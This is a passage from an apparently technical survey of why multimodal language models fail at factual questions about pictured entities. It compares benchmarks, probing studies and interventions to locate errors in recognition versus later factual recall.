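Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. ClueRL adds a second reward, which is 1 if the reasoning states a clue from a prepared list. After normalising this reward in the same way to get Âᵢᶜ, the method applies it only to the tokens that state the clue:

advantage on clue tokens = Âᵢ + λ · (L / nᵢ) · Âᵢᶜ
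advantage on all other tokens = Âᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of clue tokens in the attempt, L is the average length of an attempt and λ sets the weight of the clue reward. The ratio L / nᵢ strengthens the signal because a clue takes up only a small part of the reasoning. If an attempt mentions the keys but names the wrong painting, training can still encourage the mention of the keys while discouraging the rest of the attempt.

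Min and colleagues trained two small models only on naming questions and excluded any entity that appears in the tests from the training set. The table gives average accuracy on three naming benchmarks and three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Training | Naming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 32.6% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO | 33.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ClueRL | 34.5% | 45.7% |
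| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 35.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GRPO | 36.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ClueRL | 37.7% | 51.9% |

The gains are about two points, and ordinary GRPO provides more than half of the gain in naming. The clue reward adds less than a point, which on some benchmarks is within the variation between repeated runs.

Still, the models can't have learned the names of the test entities during training, so any real gain has to come from better use of what they already had. One sign of this is that Qwen3.5-9B became more consistent. It named the entity in all eight attempts for 693 of 2,264 pictures before training and for 794 after ClueRL. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so changes to the language model alone can reduce misrecognition a little.

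A two-point gain is small if unused knowledge explains much of the 76.3%. Either ClueRL recovers only a fraction of that knowledge, or models of this size haven't learned about many of the entities they fail to name. The clue-injection experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it excluded entities the models never recognised.

### Benchmarks that score naming separately

Benchmark designers have separated the two hops in other ways, most simply by asking only for names. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, pairs each of 3,500 pictures in nine categories with a question about what it shows. The pictures contain no text that would reveal the answer, and the answer has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Most questions concern particular entities or species, but some ask for kinds of things, such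 as a shell bag or a roll cage.

Scores on WorldVQA are low partly because of its design. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that five leading models all answered correctly and thinned out the other easy ones. The remaining questions include 28% that none of the five models could answer. This makes the benchmark better for comparing models than for estimating how often they misrecognise ordinary pictures. In the original tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. Models have since passed 50%, and LLM Reference's tracker page, *WorldVQA*, lists four results between 49.4% and 58.1%.

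WorldVQA also provides evidence for missing knowledge. Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each entity is from the frequency of its name in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large image-and-text dataset, and found that the harder questions tend to be about rarer entities. Min and colleagues regard this as complementary to their own finding. The two fit together because a model that has seen few pictures of an entity might have a weak link to its name, which works on some attempts and fails on others, or no link at all.

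The models' confidence is little help in spotting misrecognition. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer, Gemini 3 Pro gave a score of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, whether or not it was right.

In *SimpleVQA*, a benchmark of 2,025 questions in English and Chinese, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired factual questions with naming questions, which they called "atomic". For example, they paired "In what year was the person in the image born?" with "Who is the person in the image?" If a model failed the atomic question, they attributed the error to poor understanding of the image. If it still failed the original question after receiving the atomic answer as a hint, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. They ran this test on 569 difficult questions whose atomic version differed from the original.

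| Model | Original question | Atomic question | Original question with the atomic answer as a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The hint reduced errors by about 12% for GPT-4o, 26% for Qwen2.5-VL and 33% for InternVL2.5. These reductions are small compared with the 84.9% repair rate on ViQuAE, even allowing for that rate covering only misrecognised pictures. But SimpleVQA also includes questions about logic, quantities and text in images, where a model can know what the picture shows and still lack something it needs to answer. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

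A third design removes the picture altogether. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 questions about pictures and a text-only version of each. "In which year was the animated series featuring this train first released?" becomes the same question about "the little train Thomas". They measure the loss from having to use the picture as relative degradation:

relative degradation = (text-only accuracy − picture accuracy) / text-only accuracy

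GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the text-only questions and 67.6% on the pictures, a relative degradation of 12.9%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 62.0% and 37.0%, a relative degradation of 40.3%. Wang and colleagues interpret the degradation as a measure of the visual module, but a test that only supplies the name can't separate misrecognition from failed access. It would also need to ask the model to name what is in the picture, as SimpleVQA does.

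Min and colleagues report recent scores for small models on all three benchmarks. Before extra training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% on the English part of WorldVQA, 44.6% on the English atomic questions of SimpleVQA and 51.2% on the picture questions of VisualSimpleQA. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because the graders differ. For example, *ReVision* (2026) uses each benchmark's official judge (DeepSeek-V3 for VisualSimpleQA and gpt-oss-120b for WorldVQA), whereas Min and colleagues graded both with GPT-6 Luna.

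### Why the two error counts disagree

Min and colleagues conclude that recognition is the bottleneck, but in Vo and colleagues' attribution tree, most failures came after recognition. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Attribution tree | ViQuAE study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | four with 7–12 billion parameters, no long reasoning | four with 9–30 billion parameters, with reasoning |
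| Questions | popular entities, plants and animals | named entities |
| Blank-image filter | yes | none reported |
| Recognition test | yes/no questions with four names | judge reads the reasoning |
| Test with the name | picture kept | picture removed |
| Misrecognition as a share of errors | at most 31% | 76.3% |

A little of the gap arises because the tree's shares are percentages of all examples, while the 76.3% is a percentage of errors. Combining the highest share of unknown entities for any model with the lowest shares of the two kinds of fact failure gives an upper bound for unknown entities of 31% of failures on PopVQA and 29% on iNaturalist, still far below 76.3%.

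The recognition tests probably account for more. If a model calls Messi "Mac Allister" in its reasoning, its error counts as a misrecognition in the ViQuAE study. But the same model could pass the tree's yes/no test, and the error would then count as a fact failure. Nobody has run both tests on the same pictures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The share of errors that remain when the question names the entity can be compared across the two studies because it doesn't depend on how either one tested recognition. In the ViQuAE study, this share is between 11.5% and 35.2%, depending on how many of the recognised cases the name would have fixed. For Gemma on PopVQA, unknown facts alone make up more than 56% of failures. A stricter recognition test would move many of these errors to another category, but the models would still get them wrong with the name. The facts must have been harder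 for the models tested on PopVQA, or the grading stricter.

The choice of questions makes this likely. PopVQA uses popular entities, which are easier to recognise, while the iNaturalist questions can be about details such as how a particular grasshopper wards off predators. ViQuAE seems to have the opposite balance, with models often failing to name the entities but mostly knowing the facts once they have the name. A benchmark about buildings would produce mostly misrecognition if the buildings were obscure and the questions were about which country they stand in, and mostly misrecall if the buildings were famous and the questions were about their structural engineers' names.

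Vo and colleagues' blank-image filter has a similar effect. It removed every question that any of the four models answered correctly without the picture. Questions that models can guess from the wording often have common or predictable answers. A model would presumably also answer many of them correctly when given the name, so removing them leaves a larger proportion of questions about facts that are hard to recall.

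Reasoning probably reduces misrecall more than misrecognition. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning more than halved the share of facts that frontier models could not recall in text. If reasoning corrects a larger share of recall errors than of recognition errors, misrecognition will make up more of the remaining errors, even if the number of misrecognitions does not rise. The SimpleVQA results are less encouraging. The reasoning model o1-preview answered only 62.7% of the difficult questions when it received the atomic answer without the picture, although some of those questions may require more information from the picture than the atomic answer contains.

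My reading of these differences would be easy to test by running the same models on the same questions with and without reasoning, and applying both recognition tests. Until someone does this, we can't assume that either 76.3% or the tree's shares hold for multimodal models in general.

### Refusals to name people

Some developers train their models not to identify people from their faces, which further complicates questions about people. A model might strongly associate a photograph with Messi's name and still reply that it can't identify the man. This answer looks like a failure to recognise him. If the question then names Messi, the model will give his club, just as it would after a real misrecognition.

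Questions about people make up 14.3% of WorldVQA, but Zhou and colleagues left them out of the overall scores because the closed models refused to answer them so often. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* gives scores for people for only six of the 16 models, all of them open. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.9 on people, slightly above its overall score of 46.8, so faces are not necessarily harder for a model to recognise than other things. The other five scored between 7.4 and 26.2, and four of them did worse on people than overall. The benchmark provides no evidence on whether the closed models recognise people less well than other things.

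In SimpleVQA's "Person & Emotion" category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.7, compared with 50.9 overall, and GPT-4o scored 36.4, compared with 49.1 overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0, about the same as its overall 54.4. The open model InternVL2.5-78B also dropped, from 43.2 overall to 28.4, so a low score on people is weak evidence of a refusal policy unless refusals are counted separately.

VisualSimpleQA does count them, but as a total for all its questions. The last column of this table shows relative degradation recalculated using only the questions the model attempted.

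| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, with picture | Relative degradation, all questions | Relative degradation, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6% | 12.6% | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.1% | 7.4% |

Leaving out refusals reduces the apparent visual loss by about a fifth to two fifths. This correction is rough because a refusal may reflect either a policy or a lack of knowledge. Refusals can also distort the measure in the other direction. QVQ-72B-Preview refused 44.8% of the text-only questions and almost none of the picture questions, so it appeared to do better with pictures, and Wang and colleagues excluded it from the calculation.

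The grading categories also don't separate policy refusals from ignorance. WorldVQA's "unattempted" label covers both "I don't know" and "I cannot answer this question". In the clue experiments, the judge's "none" option covered refusals, hedged answers and replies that only described the picture. Testing landmarks, logos and species separately from people would avoid most of the problem, since developers have little reason to stop a model from naming a building. For people, showing that a model recognised a face it declined to name would require evidence from inside the model. Editing the image-entity binding would be the wrong repair in that case, because the binding may already be correct.

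## Where in the model a misrecognition arises

When a model calls Messi "Mac Allister", the fault may lie in the vision encoder, the connector or the language model. The clue experiments by Min and colleagues can't show which, because they supplied the missing visual detail as text. To locate the fault, researchers examine the vectors that pass from one component to the next.

### Reading the vectors with a linear classifier

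The usual tool is a linear classifier, often called a linear probe. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 to study the layers of image classifiers. The experimenter runs labelled pictures through the frozen model, records the vectors at one point and usually averages them into a single vector v per picture. The classifier then gives each possible label k a score:

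score(k) = wₖ · v + bₖ

It predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights wₖ and bₖ, and the experimenter measures accuracy on pictures that the classifier has not seen. Repeating this on the encoder's output, the connector's output and each layer of the language model shows where a label stops being readable. For a picture that the model misnames, the results would point to these faults:

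| Label readable from the encoder | Label readable from the connector | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the encoder never captured the details that distinguish the entity |
| yes | no | the connector lost them |
| yes | yes | they reached the language model, which did not use them |

The classifier is deliberately simple, since a more powerful one might do the recognition itself. A simple classifier can be almost as accurate as a more complex one. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a non-linear classifier beat the linear one by at most 0.02.

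A classifier can fail even when the information is present. Averaging over the whole picture can obscure a small detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, or the information may be in a form that a linear formula can't read. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applies classifiers to the encoders of recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and gives the same caution about its weak results.

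A successful classifier shows only that the vectors differ in a way that can be learned from labelled examples. If an experimenter trains one on fifty labelled photographs each of Messi and Mac Allister, it learns from the labels which features go with which name. The language model had to learn that link in its own training, and if it never did, it can't name Messi however good the features are. "Reached the language model but not used" therefore covers both a model that has the link but fails to use it and a model that has no link at all.

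*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) tests the connector more directly. It checks whether each picture keeps the same nearest neighbours after passing through the connector, and trains a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. Poor reconstruction of a patch shows that it lost information, but not whether that information mattered for identifying anyone.

### Comparing a model with its own encoder

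Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* They tested ten multimodal models on four sets of labelled pictures, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes such as "guinea pig". LLaVA-1.5-7B named the right class for 22.8% of the ImageNet pictures. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and CLIP on its own scored 74.8%.

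Part of that gap comes from the format, because CLIP chose from the list of classes while LLaVA wrote freely. When the researchers instead picked the class name to which LLaVA gave the highest probability, and corrected for names that it favours regardless of the picture, its score rose to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP. CLIP also has the advantage of a text encoder trained alongside its vision encoder, which lets it compare the picture with text such as "a photo of a guinea pig". LLaVA keeps only the vision encoder, so its language model has to learn again how the encoder's output relates to names.

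When LLaVA fails to name what an image shows, the information needed to recognize it often seems to be present in the model. A linear classifier on the last layer of LLaVA's language model reached 77.1% accuracy, against 85.2% for one on CLIP's features, so most of the information had passed through the entire model even though the model could not name many of the classes. LLaVA scored 82.7% on classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its multimodal training data and 3.0% on those that appeared fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes did not correlate with how often they appeared in that data.

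In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed classifiers at all three stages and repeated the test with shuffled labels to check that the classifiers were not simply learning the task from their training examples. The table gives average accuracy on dog breeds and bird species. The written answers came from questions that listed the choices.

| Model | Encoder | Connector | Language model's output | Written answer |
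|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 39.3% | 16.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 92.9% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 12.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 90.2% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |

The connectors lose only about four points in the LLaVA models and nothing measurable in the other two. The figures also put an upper limit on how many errors could start before the language model. LLaVA-1.5 gave a wrong written answer for 72.7% of the pictures, but the classifier on its connector's output failed for only 12.0%. Even if LLaVA-1.5 also answered wrongly for all of those 12.0%, the breed or species was readable from the connector's output in at least 83% of its errors.

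Chandhok and colleagues could read the label from LLaVA-1.5's final output for only 30.0% of pictures, while Zhang, Unell and colleagues reached 77.1% on ImageNet and 96.2% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. The difficulty of telling similar species apart can't fully explain this gap, because accuracy on flowers was high. Averaging over image positions can't fully explain it either, because Zhang, Unell and colleagues got 94.5% on flowers from the last token alone. The studies used different datasets, prompts and classifier training, so it is unclear whether the language model discards the information or carries it to the end without using it. The results can also depend on which layer is read. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

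Labelled examples are not always necessary. Five of the six tasks in *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) needed no trained classifier, only a comparison of the encoder's vectors with one another. One task was to find the point in a second picture that matches a marked point in the first. The researchers paired four frozen encoders with the same language model. With CLIP's encoder, direct comparison found the right match in 53.2% of cases on the simplest version of this task. The full model scored 18.1%, below the 24.5% it scored with a blank image. The vectors remained usable through the connector and most of the language model. These tasks require no names or facts, however, so they show that a language model can fail to use good visual features, but not how often this happens when it identifies someone.

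### How many individual errors had the evidence available

Average accuracies can only narrow down the cause of errors. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated the cause of individual errors on questions such as "What is the color of the car?" The questions covered colour, material and shape in about 6,000 pictures. They converted each image token inside the language model into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, rather than training a classifier on the raw vectors. If the car is yellow, "yellow" should rank above "red" and "blue" at the tokens that cover it. A small classifier then combined the rankings from all layers. This comes closer to testing a link between image tokens and words that the model itself has, because the words come from its own output vocabulary.

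By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier might report evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and counted how often the classifier then reported no evidence:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of "no evidence" on the original pictures) / (rate of "no evidence" on the noisy pictures)

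The classifier flags missing evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and the published bound implies that it detects the effect of noise about 69% of the time. If it detects truly missing evidence at least as reliably, the evidence was missing in at most 15.6 / 0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors and present in at least 77.5%. Under the same assumption, the corresponding lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

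An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues supports the diagnosis. Making the language model attend more to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. The difference suggests that the model can use some of the detected evidence, which a classifier alone can't show.

They interpret missing evidence as a reason to improve the encoder. But their measurements start after the connector, so they can't distinguish details the encoder missed from details the connector lost. The percentages also don't transfer directly to entities. Any language model's training data includes many pictures described as "red" or "yellow", but it may include a particular footballer's face with his name only a few times or never.

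### Faces and names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Messi example because it includes named people. Each model had to match a face in one picture with one of four faces in another. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others to invented people. An image generator produced new pictures of both groups in different poses and lighting. All the faces were of East Asian men, so that models couldn't use sex or ethnicity as a shortcut. The researchers compared the models' answers with the matches they got by directly comparing vectors inside the language model. Guessing would score 25%.

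| Model | Faces | Better of two ways of answering | Comparison of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | known | 77.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | unknown | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | known | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | unknown | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | known | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | unknown | 36.5% | 42.1% |

In the Qwen models, much of the detail that distinguishes one face from another reaches the language model, even for people the model can't name. The vector scores are somewhat inflated because Shahgir and colleagues report the score from the best layer for each test. Gemma's vectors score poorly, which suggests either a fault earlier in the model or a comparison that doesn't suit its vectors.

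A model can match faces without being able to name them, just as a person can match two photographs of a stranger. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) finds that facial identity is linearly readable from general-purpose encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, although they were not trained with identity labels. A more direct test for misrecognition would train a classifier on several photographs of each person in a set like PopVQA, then apply it to new photographs that the multimodal model misnames. If the classifier named Messi correctly from the connector's output where the model wrote "Mac Allister", the fault would lie after the connector.

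### Swapping CLIP for SigLIP

Another way to test the encoder's contribution is to change it while keeping the same language model. Cohen and colleagues did this with two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, one with a CLIP encoder and the other with an encoder from SigLIP, a later model of the same kind. They asked each version to name the entities in PopVQA. They write in the main text that the SigLIP version identified considerably more entities, but the counts in their results table are 844 for CLIP and 660 for SigLIP. The counts by entity type in the appendix add up to the same totals, so the mistake appears to be in the main text.

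| Entities named correctly | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Brand logos | 364 | 237 |
| Celebrities | 128 | 136 |
| Landmarks | 212 | 149 |
| Paintings | 140 | 138 |
| Total | 844 | 660 |

SigLIP's total is 22% lower, so the components before the language model matter. But logos account for 127 of the 184 missing entities, and many logos contain the brand's name, so some of the gap may reflect worse reading of text. The connectors differ as well as the encoders, because each encoder needs a connector trained for it.

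Swapping the encoder in LLaVA-MORE made almost no difference for celebrities. But the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also has a CLIP encoder but a different language model and different training, named 294 of them, more than twice as many as either version of LLaVA-MORE. LLaVA-MORE's limit on faces therefore probably comes more from the links it learned than from the choice of encoder.

Cohen and colleagues also held the image tokens in their initial state up to layer 20, so that the language model could not process them further. The SigLIP version still named almost 50% of the entities it had recognised, and the CLIP version over 30%. For those entities, the connector's output already identified the subject in a form the language model could use. Other entities needed more processing. *Too Late to Recall* finds that an entity's identity becomes readable in late layers of LLaVA-style models but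 in early layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

### What each location would mean for repair

If the encoder gives Messi and Mac Allister nearly the same vectors, training the language model to say "Messi" may make it call both men Messi. Fixing this would require a better encoder, a higher resolution or a clearer photograph. But a weak encoder doesn't always cause an error. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened the visual features and found that the language model could largely compensate.

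A loss in the connector would call for retraining it or for a route around it, such as the extra connectors in Qwen3-VL.

If visual features reach the language model but it hasn't learned to link them to the object's name, it needs training on pictures paired with that name. Zhang, Unell and colleagues added ImageNet's labelled pictures to LLaVA's usual training data, which raised its naming accuracy from 22.8% to 84.4%. Its score on multiple-choice factual questions about the same kinds of objects rose by 11.8 points to 49.8%. The original model scored 55.9% when it was given the object's name, so better recognition closed about two-thirds of the gap between its scores with and without the name. If the model has already learned the link, a prompt or training that makes it look for distinctive details could be enough, without more pictures.

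A fault is not always best repaired where it arose. Zhang, Unell and colleagues reached 85.7% on ImageNet by training only the connector, although the information was already getting through it. The new connector presumably delivered the same information in a form that the language model could turn into names. On the visual tasks of Fu and colleagues, by contrast, training the language model generally helped more than training the encoder or the connector with the same number of adjustable parameters. Most of those tasks require comparing parts of pictures, and a connector that only translates features can't make those comparisons for the language model.

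## When the entity is recognised but the fact does not come

In failed access, a model recognises Messi and has learned which club he plays for, but can't name the club when shown his photograph. Several studies have tried to isolate this failure by testing each model only on entities it can name.

### The same question with a picture and with a name

Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA for this purpose. It contains 15,395 pairs of an entity and a picture, of which 63.6% are celebrities, 18% landmarks, 14.6% paintings and 3.8% brand logos. They chose entities whose Wikipedia pages get many views and turned facts from Wikidata into at least two questions about each entity. The fact (Robin Williams, spouse, Marsha Garces) becomes "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" in the text version and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" in the picture version. Before using either version,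 they asked each model to name the subject of the picture and dropped every entity it got wrong.

| Model | Entities named | Right from picture | Right from name | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
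| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

In the naming test, LLaVA-1.5-7B named about 6% of the entities and Qwen2-VL about 20%, so the table covers only a well-recognised minority. Across the whole dataset, these models fail to name the entity far more often than they name it and then fail to recall a fact they know.

Within that minority, the drop understates failed access. Let b be the share of questions a model gets right only with the name, and c the share it gets right only with the picture. Questions it gets right both ways cancel out, which leaves

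drop = b − c

Failed access is b, so it is at least as large as the drop. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore failed to retrieve from the picture at least 39% (17.7 / 45.3) of the facts it could give from the name. The share c includes lucky guesses from clothing or setting, and the more of those there are, the more the drop understates failed access.

This effect can be large, as it was for Qwen2-VL. Its accuracy on celebrities fell from 54.4% with the name to 41.8% with the picture. On paintings it rose from 27.6% to 44.5%, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to better-informed guesses. Leaving out paintings raises the overall drop from 4.3 points to about 7. A painting's title may also be a poor substitute for its picture, since many paintings share titles. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) noticed that models recalled facts about artworks less well from the title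 than from the picture, so they added the year of completion to the title.

A gap also appears in a more recent model. *GraphSeer* (2026), which presents a method for finding images through a database of facts, includes a test of Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model named the entity for 35% and 47% of the questions. It answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photo, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. These figures include pictures whose entity the model could not name, so the gaps of two and three points mix misrecognition with failure to retrieve the fact after recognising the entity. Most of the errors remained when the question named the entity, partly because an answer counted as correct only if it matched one on a held-out list.

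### Testing only facts the model knows

PopVQA's naming test removes misrecognised entities but leaves in questions about facts the model hasn't learned. Ashok and colleagues removed those questions too. They tested seven models from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4 families on landmarks, foods, everyday objects and handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model named the thing in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and failed when given an uninformative image and no name. A model that can connect what it recognises to the facts it has learned should be able to answer every remaining question from the picture.

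On average, the models answered 84.7% of these questions correctly from the name alone and 42.1% from the picture alone. Under stricter grading by exact match, the scores were 52.9% and 23.9%, so recall from the picture was roughly half of recall from the name under both grading methods.

The filtering biases this comparison somewhat against pictures. Keeping only questions that a model gets right with the name in the prompt raises the text score almost automatically, while removing questions it can guess without the name lowers only the picture score. The 42.1% is more useful on its own, as an estimate of how often these models, when shown a picture, recall a fact that they can recall when given the name.

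The gap was widest for digits. When the question "5 + 17 =" became "the digit in the image + 17 =", average accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%, although the models had identified the digits. Since arithmetic involves no stored fact about an entity, the difficulty seems to extend beyond factual recall to using a recognised picture in place of a word.

### What a naming test leaves open

Both studies ask for the name in one prompt and the fact in another. A model that correctly names Messi in the first may not have identified him while working out which club he plays for in the second. If it sometimes mistakes the photograph for Mac Allister, it could pass the naming test, then misrecognise Messi during the factual question and answer "Liverpool". The studies would then count a misrecognition as failed access. The clue experiments by Min and colleagues used only borderline pictures of this kind,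 which a model named correctly on some attempts and not on others.

One common mistake suggests that models often identify the subject even when they get the fact wrong. When Cohen and colleagues asked for a subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child, models frequently replied with the subject's own name, so they had evidently identified the right person but failed to go on to name the relative. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't use it to work out how many of the other errors were misrecognitions. Requiring a model to name the entity on several attempts would remove many pictures that it recognises only some of the time. If a model reasons in writing, an experimenter can read which entity it settles on while answering the factual question, as Min and colleagues did.

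An open naming test is much stricter than the yes/no test behind Vo and colleagues' "unrecallable fact" label. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed their yes/no test on only about 17% of undamaged pictures. When Paraselli and colleagues gave the same model an open naming test, it passed on 44% of their celebrity examples, 10% of their building examples and 11% of their artwork examples. The two results are not directly comparable, because Paraselli and colleagues' entities are probably more obscure and they accepted only names that matched the reference text. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many "unrecallable facts" concern entities the model could confirm but not name.

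### Identifying the entity too late

When a model recognises the entity in a picture but fails to recall a fact about it, the leading explanation is late identification. The model identifies the entity only after the early MLP layers that would have added facts about it.

Cohen and colleagues swapped image tokens between two runs to find the layer at which the later parts of the prompt take up an entity's identity from the picture. In one run, for example, the model gets a picture of LeBron James and has to name him; in the other, it gets the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replace all the image-token vectors in the LeBron James run with those from the Spotify run, then let the model finish. If it answers "Spotify", the later parts of the prompt had not yet taken up a fixed identity from the original picture; if it answers "LeBron James", they had.

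In all three LLaVA models the answer switched after layer 16, the middle of the network, at about layer 17 for LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, layer 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 24 for LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. When the two entities were of different types, a swap at any layer up to 14 made LLaVA-1.5-7B name the inserted entity every time. By layer 14, the text positions had been able to read LeBron James's image tokens for 13 layers, but this had no lasting effect on the answer. In a further test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the text from reading the image tokens in the last third of the layers made little difference, but blocking it throughout the second half left the model unable to name the subject.

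These experiments show when the entity's identity reaches the rest of the prompt, but the image tokens may have held it earlier. The experiments also used only the naming prompt, so they don't show when the identity becomes available during a factual question.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff and colleagues wrote 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia with the help of GPT-4.1. Each of 14 multimodal models answered 1,000 questions about entities it could name. The text-only language model it was built from answered the same questions when given the entity's name. Eleven of the multimodal models did worse than their text-only versions. LLaVA-MORE-8B scored 23% against 41%, and Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, scored 56% against 68%. The two Gemma 3 models showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did four points better.

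Some of the eleven losses are small enough to be chance with 1,000 questions, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's three. The comparison also mixes two causes. Multimodal training changes the language model's weights in LLaVA, so the model may have lost a fact in training, or the fact may only be harder to reach from a picture. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the same model on both the name and the picture. Five of the 14 models, including the Gemma 3 pair, have no separate text-only version, so the comparison for those five presumably also used the same model for both.

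To see which layers the models use, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the entity's tokens and estimated how much each layer's response to the noise affected the answer. In the text-only models, the answer depended on the early layers at the entity's name and on the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. The LLaVA models used only the latter when they answered from a picture. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

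Venhoff and colleagues got a matching result with linear classifiers, which they trained to identify an image's class, out of 50 ImageNet classes, from the vectors at the question's tokens. Accuracy was poor in the early layers of the LLaVA models and rose sharply from the middle layers onwards, whereas in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high throughout. Because the classifiers read the question's tokens, a late rise could mean either that the identity formed late or that it formed early at the image tokens and reached the question's tokens late. ImageNet classes are also kinds of things rather than individuals, and a model may need more layers to identify a particular person than a guinea pig.

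Finally, they tried supplying the early MLP outputs that the LLaVA models were missing. For each of three models, they took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly from the picture but its text-only version had answered correctly. They ran the text-only version on the name, saved the outputs of its early MLP layers, and inserted them into the multimodal model's run on the picture. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at a random position.

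The 19-point difference is evidence that the early MLP outputs matter, but it probably overstates their effect. Venhoff and colleagues reported the best of several ranges of layers. They also chose the position that they estimated would most favour the text-only model's answer, which was correct on these questions, but did not choose the random placements this way. In addition, the inserted vectors come from the written name and carry facts about the entity, so they could correct an answer even if the model had misrecognised the picture during the factual question.

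If late identification is the cause, failed access is not clearly either misrecognition or misrecall. The model recognises Messi in time to write his name, but too late to look up his club. "Misrecall" correctly describes the behaviour, but the underlying fault may be that the first hop finishes too slowly.

### Evidence that timing is only part of the cause

If late identification impairs factual recall, the impairment should be smaller for entities that a model identifies early. Cohen and colleagues tested this on the two LLaVA-MORE models. They counted an entity as identified early if the model could still name it when they stopped the language model from processing the image tokens beyond its first few layers.

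| Model | Entities | From picture | From name | Drop (points) | Drop as share of score from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 15.4 | 44% |
| SigLIP | early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

In percentage points, the drop was larger for the entities identified early, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models do not benefit from the earlier identification. The relative drop in the last column is slightly more favourable to the hypothesis. Models know more facts about the entities they identify early, so they have more to lose, but they lose a slightly smaller share of what they know. Even so, early identification leaves most of the gap in place. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present in the image tokens but reaches the question too late.

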